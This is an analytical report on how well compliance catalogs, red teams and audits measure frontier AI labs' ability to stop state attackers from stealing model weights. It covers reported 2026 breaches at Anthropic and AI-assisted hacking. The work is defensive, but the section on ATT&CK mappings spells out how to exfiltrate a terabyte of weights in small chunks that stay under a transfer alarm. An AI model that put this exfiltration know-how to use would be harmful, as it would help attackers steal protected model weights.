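Not all the results were bad. In one test, the system kept out unauthorised remote users but not insiders, according to Lygaas's news report on GAO's findings. Lygaas also quoted GAO's view that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total because the tests were limited.

More recent figures come from the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office tells Congress whether new military systems work. In the report, "survivable" means roughly that a system can withstand the threats it is likely to meet, from missiles to hackers.

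| Period | Systems assessed for survivability | Survivable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2016 to 2024 | 132 | 40 | 30% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

Of the other six systems in 2025, DOT&E judged four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be due to chance. If the true share were still 30 per cent, a random sample of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The pass rate may also overstate survivability, since DOT&E says its tests were limited by networks that were off limits to cyber testers.

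Military systems normally go through a certification process built on the federal catalog, so most of those tested had presumably documented a large set of controls. The 30 per cent is therefore good evidence that a system can go through the process and still fail a realistic test. But DOT&E doesn't publish figures on control coverage beside its results, so it is hard to tell from them whether fuller compliance would have helped.

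Pentagon red teams are also weaker than the attackers they imitate. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between the red teams and state attackers. Three years later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* still found that shortages of staff and resources limited how well the teams could imitate a state attacker. A state could therefore very probably break into any system that a red team breaks into, and it may also be able to break into systems that the red team could not.

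*DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) says that red teams found Defense Department networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018. However, DOT&E estimated that the improvement was not outpacing likely adversaries. After 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, DOT&E concluded that even partial use of zero trust could help protect important missions if well-trained defenders ran it. DOT&E reported that red teams again found vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023 that could degrade the missions of the military's combatant commands.

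### Which failures count against the catalog

| Case | Federal requirements | Time before detection | Main official explanation | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | SP 800-53 | About 20 months, then about 11 | Leaders neglected basic controls | Mostly missing controls |
| Exchange Online | FedRAMP | About a month | Microsoft's avoidable errors and culture | Errors at Microsoft that the authorisation did not prevent |
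| SILENTSHIELD | SP 800-53 | Five months | Poor monitoring and network separation | Mostly bad operation, plus monitoring too narrow for a state |
| Weapon systems to 2017 | Defense Department rules, based on SP 800-53 from 2014 | Largely undetected during tests | Late start and basic weaknesses | Mixed; no coverage figures |

None of these cases clearly shows a state breaching an organisation that had every required control and ran them all properly, so a defender of the catalog could reasonably say that it has never been fairly tested.

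But such a trial may be almost impossible to hold. Suppose an unusually well-run agency keeps each of the 370 controls in the high baseline working 98 per cent of the time, and the controls lapse independently. The chance that all of them are working on a given day is

0.98³⁷⁰ ≈ 0.06 per cent.

Investigators will therefore nearly always find a lapse after a breach. The lapse explains the breach only if it lay on the attacker's path and fixing it would have stopped an attacker who could try another path. The OPM inquiry hedged on this point.

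If no large organisation can keep every control in a baseline working all the time, it is a weak defence of the catalog to say that it would work if implemented perfectly. A lab will have lapses too, so predicting whether its weights are safe requires knowing how well organisations resist attack at the level of compliance they actually reach. The published cases involving state attackers are discouraging.

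### Evidence that controls reduce ordinary crime

Against less capable attackers, the evidence for controls is much better. Some of the clearest results concern extra checks at login. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google published the share of attempts that two common checks blocked, by type of attack:

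| Check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

A company would get the same credit in a coverage score for using text-message codes whichever attacker it faced, but the share of attempts that get past those codes ranges from roughly none for some attackers to about a quarter for targeted attacks. A state's best operations would presumably succeed more often than the average targeted attack.

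Microsoft researchers Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) found a similarly large effect for multi-factor authentication. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, they estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent among the business accounts they studied. Google and Microsoft both have an interest in their own products looking secure, but they also have data that few others could collect.

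Insurers can study whole organisations. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. It found that organisations with certain controls were less likely to suffer a successful attack:

| Control | Times less likely | Equivalent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (secure settings on every system) | 5.6 | 82% |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.9 | 66% |
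| Multi-factor authentication, widely applied | 1.4 | 29% |

Multi-factor authentication cuts risk by 99 per cent in one study and 29 per cent in the other. Under the path model, both figures could be roughly right. The first is for one account, but an organisation has many accounts and many routes in that don't involve a login, so an attacker who finds one route closed can try another.

Cyber Essentials is a basic British certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls countered nearly all of them, though some only partly. The scheme is aimed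 at common attacks that use widely available tools, not at espionage.

The insurance figures probably overstate what the controls do, because organisations choose whether to adopt them. Suppose a certain control has no effect at all. Careful firms have a 4 per cent chance of an incident each year and careless firms 10 per cent, and careful firms make up 80 per cent of those with the control but only 20 per cent of those without. The two groups' incident rates are then

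0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 per cent and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 per cent.

Firms with the useless control appear 1.7 times less likely to suffer an incident, a larger effect than Marsh McLennan found for multi-factor authentication. The questionnaires are also self-assessments, so the answers may be generous. However, selection alone is unlikely to produce a factor of 5.6 or a 92 per cent drop, and the login studies looked at individual attempts, where selection is less of a problem. Basic controls very likely do reduce ordinary crime, but nobody has measured the size of the reduction well.

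### Two incidents at Anthropic

There is less public evidence about frontier labs. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

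Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

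Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the rules of the testing programme and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. The company sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so both companies have a stake in how the findings are received. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post and considered the problem significant. He said that outside software is a difficult risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

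Nobody has said that these systems had to follow SP 800-53, so the incident doesn't test the catalog directly. It does illustrate the boundary problem, because an assessment confined to the machines that hold the weights would not have covered the sales software, even though the low baseline includes a control on outside services. The incident also doesn't establish that the weights were safe. It is mildly reassuring that Cathedral's direct attempts failed, but they lasted only days, and RAND allows a year for an OC4 operation.

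The other incident involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access when the story broke two weeks later.

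Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its core systems, The Next Web reported. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. Even so, these were apparently hobbyists, near the bottom of RAND's scale, and one of them started with a contractor's access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be

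1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have the model. The incident makes that more plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

### Criminals, states and unpublished successes

Published breaches are a biased sample, because agencies have little reason to announce that they kept a foreign service out and may not know that they did. Suppose states attack 100 well-defended systems and 90 hold. If half of the successful intrusions become public, but only one in 100 of the failed ones, the record will contain about five breaches for every successful defence. Some successful intrusions also never come to light, which biases the record in the other direction.

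DOT&E's figures are less skewed by publicity because its reports count the systems that pass as well as those that fail. They still show most systems falling short, even though the testers are weaker than the states they imitate. Publicity alone therefore can't explain why systems under federal rules do so poorly.

The record supports treating good coverage of basic controls as a real but imprecise sign of lower risk from criminals. Missing basic controls are also a reliable warning sign of vulnerability to states, as they were at OPM, but no public case shows that a high coverage score predicts resistance to a determined state. The best evidence that catalog controls can work against a state attacker is the State Department's detection of the Exchange intruders, which depended on a log the department had paid extra for and an alert its own staff had written.

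## Methods that tie controls to attackers, and their limits

Few public cases include both a coverage figure and the result of a capable attack, so inferring one from the other requires a method that connects controls to attackers. Analysts can record which attacks each control hinders, or a standards body can write requirements with a particular attacker in mind. Evaluators can estimate how much effort a successful attack would take. Testers can attack the live system, and auditors can examine it from inside. A lab can learn more from any of these methods than from a count of controls, but none lets it work out from a list of controls its chance of stopping a state attacker.

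### Weighting controls by the attacks they hinder

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of techniques that real attackers have used. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched these techniques to controls in SP 800-53. Its analysts read each control, decided which techniques it could help prevent, and recorded 5,047 matches for 107 controls. An organisation can pick a hacking group, look up its known techniques, and see which controls address them.

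In technique T1030, which is relevant to weight theft, the attacker sends stolen data in pieces small enough to avoid setting off alarms for large transfers. The table lists seven controls against it: information flow enforcement (AC-4), continuous monitoring (CA-7), baseline configuration (CM-2), configuration settings (CM-6), boundary protection (SC-7), malicious code protection (SI-3) and system monitoring (SI-4). NIST's moderate baseline includes all seven, so a lab that has implemented the baseline has every mapped control against this technique.

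Now suppose the lab's alarm goes off for any transfer above one gigabyte. A thief splits a one-terabyte file into 2,000 pieces of 500 megabytes and sends one every ten minutes:

2,000 × 10 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 14 days.

No single transfer triggers the alarm. An assessor could fairly mark all seven controls as satisfied, and the attacker would still have the weights in two weeks. A cap on the total amount transferred would prevent this, but an assessor can't use the table to distinguish a lab with such a cap from one without it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* explains that the analysts mapped base controls and left out enhancements, so SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, has no entry of its own.

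The analysts also left out nine control families, including physical protection, personnel security, audit and incident response, because they judged that these don't block specific techniques. That is reasonable for a tool about network attacks. But 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, and the detailed logs that helped the State Department detect the Exchange intruders would fall under the audit family.

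In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Use Cases*, "coverage" of a technique means that the controls provide some mitigation, not complete protection. Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2021) qualify their mapping of a different NIST publication similarly in *Mapping Cyber Resiliency to the ATT&CK Framework*. They list the potential effects of controls that an organisation has properly tailored, implemented and used.

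Scores for effectiveness would help, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* describes a scale of minimal, partial and significant. However, the Center has applied it only to the security features of cloud platforms. In its entries for theft through an ordinary web service, such as a file-sharing site, the Center scores one of Microsoft's monitoring products as "minimal" but lists SC-7 only as "protects". According to the same page, a company's firewall rules may already allow traffic to such services.

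The number of matches is a poor substitute for missing scores when weighting controls. The nine configuration management controls have 1,120 matches, or about 124 each, while the 31 controls for system and communications protection have 513, or about 17 each. Weighting by matches would make each configuration control count about seven times as much, mainly because careful configuration helps a little against almost everything.

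The table also goes out of date. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, explains that MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year while the mappings fall behind. The Center's mapping for Amazon's cloud had gone more than three years without an update, and in that time MITRE added 107 techniques and modified 480. The Center has since promised a new release every six weeks, but more frequent releases won't help with techniques that no defender has yet observed.

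FedRAMP first worked with CISA to give each SP 800-53 control a numerical score against an NSA threat framework, according to Federal News Network's *A threat-based methodology is FedRAMP’s next step toward simplicity with rigor*. In 2022 it switched to ATT&CK and analysed the controls in its High baseline, as Edwards (2022) reports in *FedRAMP Seeks Comments on Threat-Based Scoring Approach to Authorizations*. The method involves analysing threats, then assessing the service's controls, and finally producing a risk profile for the official who decides whether to authorise the service.

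In a simple scheme of this kind, the weight of control *i* is

wᵢ = Σ fₜ × eᵢₜ,

where fₜ is the share of intrusions that involve technique *t* and eᵢₜ is the share of those attempts that the control stops. Suppose 60 per cent of intrusions involve phishing for passwords and 5 per cent involve the theft of very large files. A login check that stops half of the phishing has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. An output cap that stops 90 per cent of the large thefts has a weight of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, less than a sixth as much. But a thief who wants a terabyte of weights has to move a very large file every time. Against that thief, the cap's weight is 0.9.

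A lab needs to weight controls according to the attackers it expects, and data on ordinary intrusions will produce the wrong weighting. Even with the right weighting, the score is still a sum, so credit for other controls can hide an open path to the model weights.

### Requirements written for advanced attackers

A standards body can instead write requirements for a particular kind of attacker. NIST did this in SP 800-172, which supplements SP 800-171 with protections against advanced persistent threats. The 2021 edition has 35 requirements and assumes that such an attacker may get in. It therefore combines three strategies: an architecture that is hard to penetrate, operations that limit the damage, and systems that can keep working and recover during an attack. For each requirement, NIST lists the intended effects on the attacker, such as impeding or exposing an intrusion.

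An agency chooses the requirements that suit its programme and fills in their parameters. An assessor then decides whether the contractor meets each one. The expected attacker strongly influences the agency's choices but has very little effect on the assessor's decision. For example, one requirement calls for threat hunting. An assessor can confirm that a contractor has a hunting team without learning whether the team would detect a foreign intelligence service. NIST also treats advanced attackers as a single group, while RAND distinguishes a $10 million operation from a $1 billion one.

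CMMC Level 3 uses 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in NIST SP 800-172 and leaves out the one on two-person approval for critical operations. A contractor could therefore pass its Level 3 assessment without the control that would most directly stop a single engineer recruited by an attacker from copying a sensitive file.

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and factories, does separate attackers into levels. It numbers them SL1 to SL4, but they have no connection with RAND's levels of the same name. The standard links each level to a set of requirements, which become stricter as the attacker becomes more capable:

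| IEC level | Attacker | Example: how people log in |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental misuse | The system identifies and authenticates users |
| SL2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills | Each user has a unique identity |
| SL3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist skills | Multi-factor authentication from untrusted networks |
| SL4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources and specialist skills | Multi-factor authentication on all networks |

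An organisation first divides its plant into zones and sets a target level for each. It can set separate targets for seven kinds of requirement, including confidentiality and availability. It then compares these targets with the levels its products can support and the levels the finished system achieves. A frontier lab could use this structure to require the highest level of confidentiality where it stores weights and a much lower level for its marketing website. Rating each zone separately would also reveal weak zones that an average could hide.

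The weak point is the link between the second and third columns of the table. A committee of experts judged which login rules suit which attacker, much as RAND's interviewees judged which measures belong in each benchmark. Multi-factor authentication on every network is a sensible precaution against a well-resourced attacker, but neither standard shows that its full list of measures would keep such an attacker out.

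### Estimating the effort of an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, provides a way to compare an attack with an attacker. Evaluators look for ways to defeat a product and add up points for what each attack requires. They call this total the attack potential.

Take a hypothetical tamper-resistant box that runs a model without releasing the weights, the kind of device RAND suggests for SL5. Evaluators find a way to read the weights from its memory:

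| Factor | Possible points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to two months | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Restricted design documents | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult access) | Moderate access | 4 |
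| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | Specialised equipment | 4 |
| Total | | | 24 |

An attack that totals 20 to 24 points requires an attacker with "high" potential, the strongest class that Common Criteria certifies products against. The box therefore resists "moderate" attackers but fails the highest grade. It would pass if the attack scored one more point, because the attack would then count as "beyond high".

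This is more informative than a finding that the box has a tamper-protection control, because it specifies the attack and what it requires. But evaluators can produce a total only for attacks they think of. The result also applies to only one product in one configuration, while a lab depends on thousands of products and the people who run them.

The scale also ends too low to cover state attackers. An attack that takes more than six months scores 19, and needing several kinds of expert adds 8. The total of 27 is rated "beyond high", even if the attack needs only public information and standard equipment. A product could pass the top grade and remain vulnerable to this attack, which is well within the capacity of an OC4 operation with 100 people and a year.

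### Letting testers attack

The methods described so far all rely on an estimate of what an attacker could do. A realistic test can replace part of that estimate with an observation. In finance, the European Central Bank published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and revised it in 2025 to fit a new EU law on the resilience of financial firms.

To begin the test, intelligence specialists study who would attack this particular bank and how, and write realistic scenarios. A red team then carries them out against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the bank writes a plan to fix what they found. The authorities confirm that the test followed the rules, but the bank doesn't pass or fail.

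At a frontier lab, a red team might try to exfiltrate a dummy file as large as the real weights. A success would be much easier to interpret than a failure.

Suppose a lab claims to resist OC4, and a much smaller red team attacks it. If the claim is true, the lab would keep this team out 99 per cent of the time. If it is false, the lab might still keep the team out 80 per cent of the time, because the testers are weaker than the attacker in the claim. An observer who starts out thinking that the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true should change that estimate as follows:

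| Result | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Red team gets the file | 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5% |
| Red team fails | 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55% |

If a team smaller than an OC4 operation breaks in, the claim that the system can withstand OC4 is almost certainly false, since an OC4 operation could presumably do whatever the smaller team did. A failed attempt is only weak evidence for the claim. The difference is smaller when the testers are as capable as the attacker, because RAND's levels require only that a system will "likely" hold, and a good system can be unlucky once. A successful break-in also counts only against the system as it was on the day of the test. If the lab closes the route the testers used, the changed system needs its own test.

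Repeating the test builds confidence slowly. To be 95 per cent confident that an attempt has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, a lab would need 59 independent tests without a breach, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Run one after another at 12 weeks each, the tests would take more than 13 years, and by then few of the systems covered by the first test would still be in use.

Even this would show only that a lab can resist the red team. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that commercial red-team engagements typically last two to three months. CISA's exercise against a federal agency lasted eight months. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. An OC4 operation involves about 100 person-years, and an OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for three years involves 3,000, which is 1,200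 times the testers' effort.

A lab couldn't close this gap even with a billion dollars to spend on testers. A contract can't authorise testers to threaten an employee's family, bribe a supplier to alter a chip or tap another company's cables, and they can't buy the access that an intelligence agency has built up over decades. Government red teams come closer, because they can use classified intelligence about how particular states operate, as Mitch and colleagues point out. But a government would probably be reluctant to risk exposing its best hacking tools in a test of a private company.

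Testers can get around part of the problem by starting partway through an attack. If a TIBER-EU red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that it can test the defences further in. RAND's SL3 benchmark similarly gives testers an employee's credentials. Such a test measures the chance that the later steps of an attack succeed once the first has. The chance of the first step still has to be estimated from threat intelligence and guesswork, and the test misses any route that nobody thought to assume.

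### Auditors with access to the company

Outside raters of frontier labs have mostly lacked access to internal systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to change that with audits in which independent experts see confidential information. Weight theft is one of the risks they want auditors to cover. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

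| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, test logs and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
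| AAL-3 | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

These levels rate the audit, not the lab. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a lab reaches only SL2. A useful public rating would therefore include both levels, because "SL3 at AAL-3" deserves much more trust than "SL3 at AAL-1". If RAND rated Anthropic without internal access, as the company says, the rating reported in December would not meet even AAL-1, which requires some non-public information.

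Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. In one of their examples, a lab defends its public service well but its training machines poorly. This is the boundary problem in coverage scores, and an auditor with authority to look anywhere could largely solve it. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them are no longer true, instead of staying valid until the next annual review.

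For weight security, however, the important step comes only at AAL-3, when auditors begin to directly verify all material aspects of a company's security protocols. Brundage and colleagues thought this level very difficult at the time. Even a perfect audit of this kind would establish only which controls exist and how well they work. To judge which attackers those controls stop, the auditors would still need red-team results or one of the methods above.

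Deep access also makes auditors targets for hacking and bribery. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, and in computing environments where they can run tests without taking anything away. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Making verification compulsory

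A lab can decline an audit or choose an undemanding one. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records, to see what makes companies comply. Self-assessment worked poorly. The Defense Department once let contractors assess their own compliance, but a 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found missing multi-factor authentication and poor protection of controlled information.

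They outline four options for AI. Congress could impose security standards on developers of high-risk models, agencies could require authorisation before they buy a model, the industry could run its own certification scheme, or companies could regulate themselves with voluntary help from the government. Agency authorisation and industry certification would rely on outside auditors and scans for known flaws. Only the standards imposed by Congress would make government penetration testing compulsory, although labs could also ask for it under self-regulation.

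The compulsory scheme, which Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI (unrelated to MITRE's framework of the same name), would require every covered lab to implement a fixed set of controls roughly in line with RAND's SL3. Developers of the largest models would also have to achieve outcomes in line with SL3 and SL4, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering weights. They could choose their own methods, but the regulator would have to approve their plans, and NSA or CISA red teams would test the results.

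This combination is probably the most promising, because assessors can check the list and the outcome gives the lab a reason to go beyond it. But since no test can show that a lab prevents theft by a state, the regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are subjective. They also note that CISA's red teams shrank in 2025 and that the Pentagon's were already short of staff. Because labs may not want government hackers in their networks, Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which testers work openly with a lab's defenders.

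The scheme would assign labs to tiers by the computing power used in training, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in about 27 months, and would fall into a lower tier.

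### When attackers have better AI

AI models are changing how much an attacker can do with a given team and budget. In June 2026, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that frontier models could carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in a widely used hacking benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had broken through a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, argued that these results followed a long trend.

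The British government estimates that models' capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, down from every eight, according to attacksurfaceai. That means they grow at least eightfold in a year, compared with a little less than threefold before. Success on a benchmark doesn't translate directly into success against a defended lab, but attackers already use AI models. Meserole reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents from reconnaissance through to data theft, and that unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written by AI.

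RAND defines its attacker categories by people, time and money, so better AI raises what each category can achieve. If OC3 operations score 1 on an attack vector and OC4 operations score 3, the defence against it belongs at SL4. If AI tools then raise the OC3 score to 2, the defence moves down to SL3, and a lab without it may no longer achieve SL3 although nothing at the lab has changed. The lab would still meet RAND's published SL3 benchmark, which is itself a list from 2024, until somebody revised it.

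AI can also lower an attack-potential score. If AI lets a proficient attacker defeat the tamper-resistant box in a week, when an expert used to need two months, the score for time falls from 7 points to 1 and the score for expertise falls from 6 to 3. The total drops from 24 to 15, so the box no longer resists attackers with moderate attack potential, even though it hasn't changed.

A coverage score does not change when attackers get faster. SI-2, the catalog's control on repairing flaws, lets an organisation set its own deadline for installing updates. Attacksurfaceai reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A lab with a 30-day deadline gets the same credit for SI-2 in both years, although in 2022 it would typically have installed the update months before an exploit was confirmed, and in 2026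 it could be exposed for more than 29 of the 30 days.

A lab can shorten the deadline, and NIST and FedRAMP can revise their documents, but revision is slow. FedRAMP has acknowledged that many of its current requirements and guidance statements rest on outdated approaches.

As more groups become capable of attacking, the number of attempts also rises. If each group has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with five groups and 64 per cent with 50. But AI can't supply everything that an OC4 operation has. A criminal group with an excellent hacking model still lacks a state's legal cover, intercepted communications and officers who can approach an employee in person. The number of groups attacking through software should therefore grow first, while human and physical attacks should still come mostly from states.

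Defenders also benefit from the same tools. Meserole expected the worst effects at small water utilities, hospitals and local governments with weak defences, while frontier labs have the staff and models to find many of their own flaws first. Testing should also become faster. If an AI red team needed 12 hours per attempt, 59 attempts would take a month instead of 13 years. But repeated runs of one model would probably miss the same flaws, so they wouldn't count as 59 independent tests. They also wouldn't test whether an engineer would take a bribe.
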